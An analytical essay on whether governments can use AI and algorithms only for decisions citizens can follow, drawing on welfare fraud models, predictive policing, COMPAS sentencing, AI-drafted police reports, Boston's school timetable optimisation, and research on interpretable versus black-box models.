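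When the data is bad, officials need to test the model's results. Nobody could have predicted the reversal in Amsterdam by reading the 15 inputs, and the city found it only by counting whom the model wrongly flagged. It could have done the same count for a black-box model. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (2026), Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a black-box fraud model that a major Dutch city had used. They identified five types of hazard that the model could have created, without counting actual victims, and judged that several major hazards would have remained if the city had used an interpretable model.

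A right to appeal achieves little if people don't use it. Manthorpe reports that the Australian department wrote to 114,653 people with Robodebt debts to tell them they could ask for a review. Only 707 did, or about 0.6%. The department didn't explain in the letter why many of them had a 10% penalty on their debt, or that a reasonable excuse could remove the penalty. A clearer letter would probably have prompted more reviews, but random checks are needed to find the mistakes that nobody reports.

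The restriction may also be more valuable than these cases suggest. They became scandals because lawyers, journalists or officials eventually worked out what had gone wrong, which is easier when a system averages income than when it combines several hundred decision trees. A more complex system could be doing similar harm without anyone noticing. This is a reason for caution about black boxes, but the known cases can't show how often it happens.

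The restriction also doesn't affect the reasons governments adopt such schemes. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that Australia's reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of the harm. Robodebt began under a minister who had promised to be a "welfare cop", as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. A department under such pressure could write clear letters and still demand money that people didn't owe.

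## Policing: secrecy, and the worry that disclosed rules will be gamed

A welfare office can usually write clearer letters without making its own work harder. Police often say they can't explain their systems because offenders would learn from the explanation how to avoid detection. Companies that sell software to police and courts defend secrecy on the ground that competitors could copy their product. If either reason is sound, the restriction would have greater drawbacks in policing than in welfare.

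### Chicago's list of likely shooters and victims

From 2012, Chicago police scored people on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot within the next 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs to the last two versions, which included people's age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence and illegal weapons, and how many times they had been shot or assaulted. The older version also counted drug arrests and gang membership.

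The model scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. An arrest for speeding was enough to get a score, but gunshot victims with no arrests did not get one, even though being shot counted as a sign of risk in the model.

The police used the scores to offer some people social services, but also as one possible reason to select people for tougher prosecution. Some people whom officers warned because of their scores may have faced harsher charges at their next arrest, even if they had no convictions.

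The inspector general found that the police themselves did not understand the list well. One district commander thought about 95% of the people on it were gang members or associates, while the department's data showed that 16.3% were confirmed members. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Senior staff said no outside agency could see the scores, but the sheriff, the mayor's office and the prosecutors had all received some of them.

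The secrecy was also incomplete. The city had published part of the data, and an analysis held by the AI Incident Database describes how outsiders could use it to work out which factors mattered. They found that gang membership had little predictive value.

The department closed the program in November 2019. The federal grant had run out, and the department had no plan to continue without it. It had not obtained the algorithm from the university team that built it, so it could not have properly explained a score to anyone who asked.

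### Los Angeles: points for people and boxes for places

Los Angeles police ranked people under a program called LASER, using a points system that anyone could add up. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes the program. From 2017, a person received 5 points for gang membership and 5 for being on parole or probation. Each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years added 5, as did each incident with a gun. Each "quality police contact", which staff explained as a recorded encounter connected with a gun, added 1. A man on probation with one violent arrest and three such contacts would have 13 points. Each police district was supposed to list the 12 people with the highest totals so that officers could visit them or check on their parole.

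Many officers ignored the table. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. Five of the eight districts the inspectors visited chose people based on informal tips from colleagues, and two didn't use points. Where the database gave a breakdown, 44% of people had at most one arrest for a violent crime. A person with zero points would have had an obvious complaint if the police had told him his total.

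Four of the eight districts did send people letters saying that the police had noticed their repeated arrests. The letters were meant to deter them, and deterrence works only on people who know that the police are watching.

The department suspended the program in August 2018 and planned a narrower version, in which people could learn that they were on the list and appeal. The police chief cancelled it the following spring, saying that the department would not use programs that failed to produce results, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program*. Courthouse News reports a more basic objection from activists in the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, who thought the department's tools relied on data from racial profiling. The inspectors found that the list's racial make-up roughly matched that of arrests for violent crime, but this doesn't answer the objection if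 profiling also affected the arrests.

The department also used PredPol, a program that marked small boxes on a map where car thefts and break-ins were most likely in the next 12 hours. It used ten years of data on the type, place and time of crimes, and no information about individuals. In an earlier experiment, crime was almost twice as likely in PredPol's boxes as in those that police analysts chose, and patrols there reduced expected crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction the analysts achieved. The inspector general could not tell whether everyday use worked as well. Two systems for recording patrol time gave very different totals for one district, 3,877 hours and 901 hours. About 74% of visits to the boxes lasted less than a minute.

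### A prison sentence and a trade secret

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending from a person's criminal file and an interview. COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

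The company behind COMPAS, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the information behind his sentence was accurate. In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the judges upheld the sentence without dissent, for three main reasons:

- Loomis could check the facts that went in. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times.
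- He could argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.
- The scores had not decided the case, since the trial judge said he would have given the same sentence without them.

The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must warn judges that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minorities.

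The first reason answers only part of Loomis's complaint. He could confirm the 12 arrests, but he couldn't tell whether COMPAS gave them too much weight. The warnings are also inadequate, because a judge who knows that the weights are secret still can't tell how far to discount the score. The third reason makes it hard to see why the judge needed the score. If it made a difference, Loomis should have been able to examine it, and otherwise the judge could have left it out.

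The court didn't understand COMPAS either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

Secrecy wasn't needed to stop Loomis from gaming his risk scores. The court noted that the scores depended largely on criminal history, which he couldn't change. He might have lied in the interview about drug use or criminal friends, but he could guess which answers would look bad without seeing the weights. The secrecy protected Northpointe's business, and a government can do that without hiding the method from defendants. It can refuse to buy software whose supplier won't allow disclosure, or a judge can let the defendant's expert inspect the method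 under a confidentiality order. The EU's highest court has also ruled that a trade secret doesn't automatically justify withholding an explanation.

### What drivers and defendants learn in 2026

Some people don't learn that a prediction played a part in their case. Cox (2026) revealed in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* that US Border Patrol teams analyse people's financial activity and pass names to local police, who pull those people over without suspecting them of any particular crime.

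One of those drivers was Kyle Olson, whom a Montana trooper stopped on a highway. *The Highway Tip Sheet* (Uncovered Investigates, 2026) recounts that the trooper gave an obstructed number plate as the reason and did not mention at the roadside that a federal tip had preceded the stop. The stop led to criminal charges. According to Davis (2026), the agency declined to explain what financial data it uses or whether it gets warrants, citing operational security. Olson could dispute whether his plate was obstructed, but that would not tell him why the federal analysts had picked him out.

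Police also use language models to write reports. Draft One, a product of the body-camera company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a first draft, which the officer then edits. Techdirt reports that Axon's chief executive thinks it could free up 25% of an officer's time. ABC 10 News' *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a small but growing number of users in Michigan.

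In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) rightly says that this is the safest kind of error, since everybody notices it. A tired officer could easily miss the error in a draft that says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he had only reached towards it. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, adds that a company selling several police products has an interest in how reports describe those products, though he gives no case of a company acting on that interest.

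A court in Arizona has started to ask how much of a police report the AI wrote. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) describes a November 12 arrest after which the officer disclosed using Draft One and then reviewing and editing its text. Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel found enough evidence for two minor charges, but gave the report limited weight because it included so little about what the AI had contributed. He rejected a more serious charge mainly because the report didn't show that the alleged victim feared immediate injury.

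Two days before that arrest, the county's prosecutors had emailed police a template disclosure stating that the officer used AI only as a writing aid and that every fact came from the officer's own investigation. An officer who began with Draft One could hardly sign that honestly, because the software chose which events on the recording to include. A defendant would learn more from the first draft, which her lawyer could compare with the recording and the final report.

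### When disclosure helps people cheat

Once Mara's rent office publishes its 10% threshold for income gaps, a man who earns 1,600 can declare 1,441. That puts him under the income limit of 1,500, and the gap is too small to trigger an investigation. He loses no income by giving the false figure. But if the office publishes that a missing payslip counts against people, the easiest response is to hand in the payslip, which is what the office wants.

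The effect of disclosure depends on how much a person gains by avoiding a flag, how hard it is to fake the input, and how hard it is to change the conduct it reflects.

- If faking costs less than both the gain and a real change, people will fake the input and disclosure does harm.
- If a real change costs less than both the gain and faking, people will change their conduct. This is useful if the law wants the change, but not if Mara puts off a move she needs.
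- If faking and changing both cost more than the gain, people will carry on as before, so disclosure does no harm.

Age belongs in the last group. Chicago's model gave younger people higher scores, but people can't change their age. They can't change their past arrests either. They can avoid future arrests by obeying the law or by hiding crimes better, but offenders already have good reason to hide their crimes, so disclosing that arrests count would add little incentive.

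Chicago's use of past assaults is more troublesome. A man who knows that being a victim raises his score might stop reporting attacks on him. The police could reduce this risk by using that input only to offer people help.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for patrol locations. If the police publish tonight's boxes, a car thief can work a few streets away. Someone with the exact formula and up-to-date crime records could also work out the boxes, so the police may have to keep the formula secret too. They can still publish what kinds of data they use, where they patrolled last year and whether crime fell. People may also be able to change their financial patterns easily, so the Border Patrol has some reason to hide the patterns it looks for, but this doesn't justify hiding whether it gets warrants.

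Officers can game a score too. In Los Angeles, a stop could add a point if the officer's notes connected it with a gun, and the program's guidance suggested stopping people on the list. So an officer who wanted to keep someone on the list could help raise that person's score. If the police tell people their scores and what the points are for, those people can challenge a false entry.

### Keeping secrets from thieves and from judges

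The worry about gaming is a reason to keep some information from people who might exploit it, but not from judges or auditors, who have no reason to do so. Chicago's inspector general found the outdated scores and published that finding without helping anyone avoid the police.

Defendants and their lawyers are a harder case, because they could pass on what they learn. But once the police have stopped someone, they no longer need secrecy to keep that person from being warned about the stop. A court can also show the evidence to a lawyer or expert on condition that they keep it confidential.

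Audits are a poor substitute for disclosure if they come too late. Chicago's inspector general reported almost eight years after the scoring began, when the program had closed. The Los Angeles report came more than seven years after police first used LASER. Its inspectors examined 101 cases closely, but for 42 of them the police supplied no copy of the bulletin meant to tell officers about the person. A police force that wants to keep a system secret should have to let outsiders test it before using it and regularly afterwards, and publish the results.

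### What the restriction would forbid

The restriction would forbid courts from using COMPAS as Wisconsin did. That seems right, since the secrecy did little to prevent cheating and Loomis's liberty was at stake. It would also forbid scores like Chicago's unless the police published the formula and told people how it applied to them. The restriction would allow LASER's table if people could see their own points, but it would do nothing about officers who ignored the table and chose people based on tips.

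A rule limiting AI to decisions citizens can follow would probably allow AI-drafted police reports too, because an officer still decides whether to make an arrest and the defendant can read the stated reasons. But those reasons may not be the officer's own. A duty to keep and disclose the first draft would address that problem more directly than the rule would.

Keeping tonight's patrol map secret is a defensible exception if the system behind it is audited, because publishing the map would defeat its purpose and the map alone doesn't give police a reason to stop anyone. Stops and searches of particular people are much harder to exempt. The usual safeguard is that officers need a separate reason to stop someone, and the approved Los Angeles bulletins stated that being on the list was not enough. But an officer who wants to stop a flagged driver can often find a traffic violation, such as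 an obstructed plate. The safeguard offers little protection unless the officer must record the flag and the driver's lawyer can find out about it.

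## Bus routes and school timetables: plans that contain no reason for any one resident

Cities set school hours, bus routes and traffic lights by looking for one plan that works for everybody at once, so each family's place in the plan depends on all the others. A parent who asks why their daughter's school will start at 7:15 next year may find that there is no reason specific to their family, whereas somebody could tell a driver whom police stop on a federal tip why the analysts picked him out.

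### Three schools and ten buses

A hypothetical town has a high school and two elementary schools, East and West. Each school needs ten buses to bring in its pupils. If all three start at 8:30, the town needs 30 buses. If they start an hour apart, the same ten buses can serve all three. Boston saved roughly $100,000 a year for each bus it removed. At that rate, staggering the start times would save the town $2 million a year.

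But one school has to start first. There are six possible orders, and all of them need ten buses. These are today's order and three others:

| 7:30 | 8:30 | 9:30 | What the order favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | East | West | Leaving things as they are (today) |
| East | High school | West | Teenagers' sleep, with small changes |
| East | West | High school | Sleep and early release for young children, moving neither elementary school by more than an hour |
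| West | East | High school | Sleep and early release, moving only two schools |

The number of buses is no basis for choosing between these orders. An optimisation program needs a weight for each aim, and the weights determine which order it ranks best.

Suppose the town picks the third order, and an East parent asks why her son must start at 7:30. The town wants teenagers to sleep longer and young children to get home early, and it won't move an elementary school by more than an hour or buy more buses. None of these reasons is specific to her son. He could start at 8:30 if West went first, or if the town paid another 1 million a year for ten more buses. Removing Mara's flag would not affect any other applicant, but East can start later only if another school takes the early start or taxpayers pay for more buses.

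A real city has far more than six options. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* repeats an estimate that the number for Boston is 1 followed by 120 zeros. The program that Boston used starts with a timetable, changes the hours of one school or a few at a time, and stops when no such change improves the result. If it changes one school at a time, the district can truthfully tell a parent that changing only her school's hours would make the plan worse by the district's own measure. An auditor could check that claim, but the check wouldn't show that the measure was right, or that no better plan could be found by changing several schools' hours together.

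### Boston's bus routes

In 2017 Boston's school district held a contest for software to plan its bus routes and school hours. A team from MIT won, and *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes its method. The program assigns pupils to stops within walking distance and links the stops into trips. It prepares several sets of trips for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. Then it picks one set for each school so that buses can go on to other schools with the least waste. A child's route may therefore not be the best one for her own school, because it suits a school across the city.

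Ten planners used to spend thousands of hours drawing these routes by hand, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses*. The program found a plan that needed 530 buses instead of 650. The district removed only 50 buses at first, which saved almost $5 million a year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* adds that the savings are hard to determine because other transport costs kept changing, and that many buses were still late in 2019.

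Boston kept the new bus routes, although no parent could have followed the calculation that produced them. The routes probably caused little trouble because most families' days stayed much the same.

### A timetable that changed 85% of schools

Setting school hours was a harder problem. In 1990 Boston divided its schools among three start times and promised to rotate them every five years, but never rotated them. By 2017, 74% of high school pupils started before 8:00, which is bad for teenagers' sleep, and a third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later.

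Parents and staff told the district they preferred starts between 8:00 and 8:30. But at one large elementary school, every start time on the list had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. The designers also found that even slightly more popular hours could require dozens of extra buses. So the district chose broader aims, including later high schools, earlier release for young children and priority for pupils with special needs. It also considered keeping the overall change small, but The Regulatory Review reports that the other aims took precedence.

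The plan would have cut the share of high school pupils starting before 8:00 to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 to 15%. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, it would have saved another $12 million a year. It would also have changed the hours of about 85% of schools, by a median of one hour. At 17 elementary schools, the change would have been two hours or more, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017).

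The district had first consulted people, holding 17 meetings and hearing from about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff. But Boston Public Schools' slides for the School Committee, *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), suggest that it had met only about 400 of them in person. Most of the others had answered a survey, and families at poorer schools answered less often. One question asked people to rate each start time from 1 to 7, which shows what they would like but not what they would give up to get it.

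The School Committee approved the policy unanimously in December 2017. When families then saw the hours for their own schools, some learned that an elementary school would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30. More than 80 people signed up to complain at a committee meeting, where some carried signs reading "Families over algorithms". A petition gathered over 8,000 signatures. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. He wrote in *Read Boston superintendent's letter* (2017) that it disrupted family schedules more than the district had intended. Six months later he was no longer superintendent, according to Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All*.

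### Equal hours and unequal burdens

The district defended the plan as fairer, and it was by one measure, the racial gap in early starts. WGBH (2017) reported that 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino pupils. Under the plan, just under half of each group would have done so. It would have closed the gap by giving early starts to many more children in every group, including the Black and Latino children it was supposed to help.

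The results were better for pupils of all ages combined. About 54% of each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, compared with 39% of white pupils previously. Teenagers must have made up most of the gain, since so many younger children were moving to start times outside that hour.

The Boston NAACP and two other groups rejected the district's measure altogether. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, they argued that spreading the changes equally was not fair, because parents of colour more often have low-paid jobs with fixed hours. When an elementary school finishes before 2:00, these parents have to pay for afternoon childcare. One YMCA charged more than $700 a month for two children, about a third of the income of a family of four at the poverty line.

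As in Amsterdam, someone had to choose what to equalise. The district could have evenly spread the early starts, the disruption, or the hardship the disruption caused. Hardship is the most difficult to measure, and parents knew much more about it than the district did.

### Why the parents refused

Ellen Goodman, the law professor who wrote both Regulatory Review essays, mostly blames the process. The district asked people about their values in the abstract but never let them try the model. The contest required software but no way to explain it. She suggests a "due process tool" that would show a family how changing its school's hours would affect everyone else. She also acknowledges that too many families might have found the change unacceptable however well the district explained it.

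In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Joi Ito puts more weight on misunderstanding. Ito, then an MIT professor, had signed a newspaper article against the plan before he met its designers. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where about 15% of families are white. He now thinks people who understood the aims would have agreed that the new timetable was better overall, though he doubts that privileged families would have given up good school hours voluntarily.

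The designers have explained the reform's failure in more than one way. Bertsimas thought the people who liked the old hours had the most to lose and found it hard to see the big picture. Martin, another of the original designers, writes instead with Drossman and Jacquillat in *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) that the reform failed because people felt excluded.

Boston can't show whether a better explanation would have won parents over, because nobody presented the same timetable with one. It might have worked if parents objected because they misunderstood the plan, but not if they objected because they were losing something they valued. Still, parents facing a 7:15 start had understood the part that affected them, and the civil rights groups knew the district's equity analysis when they rejected it.

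There is better evidence that people learned about the trade-off too late. Few parents had realised that later start times for high schools would mean earlier ones for elementary schools, according to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018). If the district had made this clear before the vote, many parents would still have objected, but the weights would have been easy to change then. Michelle Wu, the city council's president, wanted no school's start time to move by more than an hour. The designers could have added that limit and shown everyone what the city would have to give up to meet it.

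### San Francisco's second attempt

San Francisco changed the hours of all 133 of its schools in 2021, with help from Delarue and Martin. This time the designers gave officials a spreadsheet rather than a single best timetable. Officials could tick the constraints they cared about and see a new timetable within tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston, according to UVA Darden. To get that speed, the designers accepted a rougher estimate of bus costs. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that the district still saves more than $5 million a year.

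INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of the elementary school families and staff surveyed a year later approved. But Patel analysed 6,304 responses in *Surprise?* (2023) and found an average satisfaction of only 3.26 out of 5. Satisfaction seems to have depended heavily on which hours people got. Parents who got their first choice of start time averaged 4.09, those who got their second choice 2.73, and those who got their third 1.84.

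The designers credit their tool, which may well have helped. But a California law had made later starts compulsory for older pupils, so the city couldn't keep its old timetable as Boston did. Pupils had also been learning at home during the pandemic, which made a new timetable easier to introduce. UVA Darden describes the spreadsheet's users as policymakers, although Drossman and colleagues also mention parents. The reform is good evidence that officials should be able to explore the options themselves, but much weaker evidence about whether parents could follow the result.

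Drossman and colleagues have since built chatbots that could make such a tool usable by people who can't express their wishes mathematically. A parent might say that she doesn't want her child's school to start too early, and the chatbot would turn this into a constraint, run the program and propose a timetable. In tests with ten schools, other language models played the parents and officials, each with its own hidden way of scoring timetables. These models got the timetable they scored highest 65% of the time after a conversation, but only 17% of the time after a single exchange.

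No real parents took part in these tests, and in each conversation the chatbot looked for the timetable that suited one person. An East parent could use such a chatbot to learn how her preferred hours would disadvantage West, but the town would still have to choose between the two.

### Louisville's buses and New York's cameras

During a shortage of drivers, the school district in Louisville, Kentucky, hired AlphaRoute, which WHAS11's *What we know about AlphaRoute* describes as a former MIT start-up, to design new school hours and bus routes. The plan failed on the first day of school, 9 August 2023, when the last children got home just before 10 p.m. The district then cancelled classes for more than a week.

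Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout* (2024) reports that AlphaRoute asked how many seconds to allow at each stop, an employee answered "60?", and the company used 30. It also scheduled many pupils to arrive only five minutes before the bell. If each stop took 60 seconds, a bus with 12 stops would run six minutes late, miss the bell and start its next trip late. In Boston, the designers scheduled buses to arrive 10 or 15 minutes early to allow for such delays.

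Prismatic Services' audit, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, found that the district had left its own transport department out of the planning. The final routes arrived about three weeks before term and omitted some pupils. AlphaRoute and a senior district official disputed parts of the audit, according to Louisville Public Media (2024).

Parents could see that something was wrong without understanding the optimisation. Government Technology reports that the plan had some pupils walking half a mile along a road without sidewalks to catch a 6 a.m. bus for a 100-minute ride. Having drivers test the routes before term would have revealed more than any explanation of the software. The auditors did find one problem, similar to Boston's, that explanation could have solved. The school board had approved a new system for assigning pupils to schools before staff made clear that it would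 also require new hours and routes.

Fines from New York's bus-lane cameras differ from all these plans because each fine has a reason that concerns one person. The cameras, mounted on city buses, use AI to spot vehicles blocking the lane. George Han received about ten tickets for a car he had parked legally. NBC New York reports that nobody had programmed the cameras to recognise the legal parking zones along that lane. This error produced about 800 tickets, and about 3,000 more went out during what should have been a 60-day warning period, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025).

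Han could follow the stated reason, and he knew it was false. He had little success in court, and the apologies came only after he went to a local television station. The city says a person reviews each of the more than 40,000 violations its automated cameras record every day. But Jalopnik's *New York City's $83 Million AI Bus Cameras* repeats NBC's report that the city wouldn't say how many reviewers it has or how they missed these errors. The transit authority cancelled the tickets and refunded the fines. The restriction would have allowed these cameras, so drivers like Han would still have needed better testing and an effective way to appeal.

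### Why few people ask about traffic lights

Software that times traffic lights also gives no reason for any one person's wait, yet few residents ask for one. A driver at a red light loses less than a minute and may get a green light at the next junction. But when a school's start time moves to 7:15, a family that arranged jobs and childcare around the old hours is worse off every school day for years.

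Traffic lights become more like school timetables when the same people lose out each time. Suppose a new setting saves 60 drivers 10 seconds each but makes 20 pedestrians each wait 50 seconds longer. The drivers save 600 seconds in total and the pedestrians lose 1,000, but a program that counts only vehicles will still recommend the new setting. People who walk to the shops there will then wait longer every day. They should be able to find out that the program doesn't count pedestrians, though they don't need an explanation of each red light.

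### Following the choice between plans

Read literally, the restriction would forbid Boston's program, since no parent can follow its search through so many timetables. But the old timetable was no easier to justify. In 2017, schools that started at 7:30 did so mainly because officials had assigned them that time in 1990 and never rotated the hours. Bertsimas and colleagues add that when districts change hours piecemeal, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit most.

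Of the four things a resident might want to follow, the aims and trade-offs matter most here. A city can publish several complete timetables, showing for each the cost, the number of pupils who start early and the schools that lose out. It can then explain why it prefers one. Parents could argue with that choice without understanding the software. This is close to the system-level justification that Pamuk proposes. Parents also all learn of the change at the same time, as the British school-leavers did.

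It also matters who is responsible. The signs in Boston blamed algorithms, but officials had chosen the aims. As Martin told MuckRock, an algorithm "cannot choose your policy".

Some decisions inside a plan still depend on one person's circumstances. About 5,000 pupils in Boston have special needs that require a bus to their door. If the district refuses a child this service, it should give her parents a reason specific to her, regardless of how the program arranges the routes.

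For everyone else, the only answer to "why us?" may be that some school had to start first. If East and West are alike in everything the town considers, any further reason would be made up. The town could rotate the early start, as Boston once promised to do, or use part of the 2 million it saves to fund after-school care at whichever school starts early.

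## What simple models cost in accuracy, and whether explanations of complex ones are true

Unlike an early school start, a flag from the rent office is caused by something in Mara's own file, even if nobody can trace what. If the office has to let her follow the cause, it can switch to an interpretable model, which may find fewer of the applications with serious errors. Or it can keep the tree model and send her an after-the-fact explanation, which may be untrue.

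### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that replacing a complex model with a simple one usually loses little accuracy when the data is a table whose columns mean something, such as age, income or the number of earlier claims. Short lists of rules and simple weighted sums often predict about as well on such data as neural networks or large collections of decision trees. When her team worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, the methods they tried on a fixed set of data differed in accuracy by at most 1%. They gained much more from models they could read, because these helped them find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it.

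Her explanation is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Write L(f) for the error rate of a model f, f* for the best model anyone has found, and ε for a small tolerance. The set contains every model f for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

In one version that *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) gives, researchers measure the error on cases they held back from training. If the best model gets 4% of them wrong and the tolerance is half a percentage point, every model that gets at most 4.5% wrong is in the set. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why a simple model is probably among them:

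1. Many outcomes are noisy, meaning that two people with identical files may go on to do different things.
2. Noise limits how well any model can predict, so many different models end up about equally accurate.
3. Where many complex models are about equally good, there is usually a simpler model close to one of them that predicts nearly as well.
4. So an accurate model that people can read often exists.

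The third step fails if simple models can't imitate the complex ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models, which score each fact separately and add the scores, do worse on data where combinations of several facts matter most. For example, if a missing payslip is a warning sign only for people who are paid in cash and have just changed jobs, an additive model still has to give it the same score for everyone.

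Someone also has to find the simple model. One method is to search for the model with the lowest value of

(share of past cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules it uses)

If λ, the penalty for each added rule, is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. This search is hard even for computers, and older software takes shortcuts that can produce 200 conditions where five would do. A town that gets poor results from an old decision-tree program therefore can't conclude that no accurate tree exists. Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analyst trained to look for one.

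### COMPAS and a model with three rules

The best-known comparison involves COMPAS, the secret program whose scores the judge saw before sentencing Eric Loomis. A learning algorithm produced a short set of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the rules and COMPAS made each kind of mistake at similar rates on data from Broward County, Florida, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors.

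The extra factors also create more chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

This comparison is weaker evidence for simple models than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS and it is not a complex learned model. Its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. The Florida data show that the secret formula was no more accurate than the three rules, but they can't show how the rules would compare with the best black box available in 2026. And a 19-year-old man with no criminal record can understand the first rule perfectly and still object that it counts his age and sex against him.

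### Results from 2025 and 2026

In newer tests on tables of data, the gap in accuracy between simple and complex models is mostly small. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that explainable boosting machines, the kind of model Amsterdam used for Smart Check, were competitive with two standard black-box methods on data sets such as census incomes and heart disease. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. For predicting a quantity, the same few methods tended to do best, and researchers could tell from the data which one would. The best method was harder to predict for sorting cases into classes, which is what the rent office does, so the office would have to try several on its own files.

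*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) measures the gap in accuracy between a simpler method and a black box. The black box is a tabular foundation model, which can make predictions from an office's past cases without further training. The method first fits one weighted sum to the black box's predictions for all past cases. For each new case, it uses the black box to find the most similar past cases, then fits a second weighted sum to correct the first one's errors on them. The two sums together give the score. Across 386 tests, the method scored 1.1 percentage points below the black box. It beat CatBoost, a widely used black box made of many decision trees, in 266 of them.

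These scores are interpretable in the researchers' sense, but a resident might disagree. Because the method fits a new correction for each person, a recent move could add 0.05 to Mara's score and nothing to her neighbour's. She could follow her own sum but couldn't check whether the office treats her and her neighbour alike. The sum also doesn't show why the black box's comparison uses those past cases. The rent office's points table is cruder, but it's the same for everyone.

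### Is a small gap worth it?

Suppose the office receives 10,000 applications, of which 500 contain serious errors, and it can investigate 700.

| | Simple model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong applications found | 300 | 325 |
| Wrong applications missed | 200 | 175 |
| People investigated needlessly | 400 | 375 |

The complex model is better on every line. But suppose the simple model's letters give reasons so clear that 25 of the 400 people can stop the inquiry before it starts, perhaps by showing that the tax record still includes a job they have left. That would leave 375 needless investigations, as many as with the complex model. The office would still miss 25 more wrong applications than it would with the complex model. It could investigate the next 25 people on its list, but that would find only some of the errors and put more innocent people through an investigation.

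The example favors the simple model because it assumes that the complex model's letters help nobody. The complex model leads to 375 people being investigated needlessly. If a list of facts let 1 in 25 of them stop the inquiry, 360 would remain, and the simple model's letters would have to work for 1 in 10 people to match that. The result also depends on the accuracy gap, which is half a percentage point here (600 mistakes for the simple model and 550 for the complex one). With a gap of 1.1 points, as in Eisenberg and colleagues, the simple model would find only 270 wrong applications and investigate 430 people needlessly. About 1 in 8 of those people would have to stop the inquiry to bring the number down to 375.

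An office could measure this share by sending detailed reasons to a random half of the people it flags and counting how many inquiries end early in each half.

Rudin proposes that nobody may use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule is weaker than the restriction, because the rent office could keep its complex model if it really did find 25 more errors. She also suggests a milder duty to publish how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even that duty would make the office try interpretable methods, which it might otherwise never do.

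### Case files in free text

Much of a welfare office's information is in letters, medical reports and caseworkers' notes, which a points table can't process. Rudin limits her argument to noisy problems and accepts that neural networks dominate language and images, where the right answer is usually definite. So her argument doesn't show that a simple model could match a language model that reads case files.

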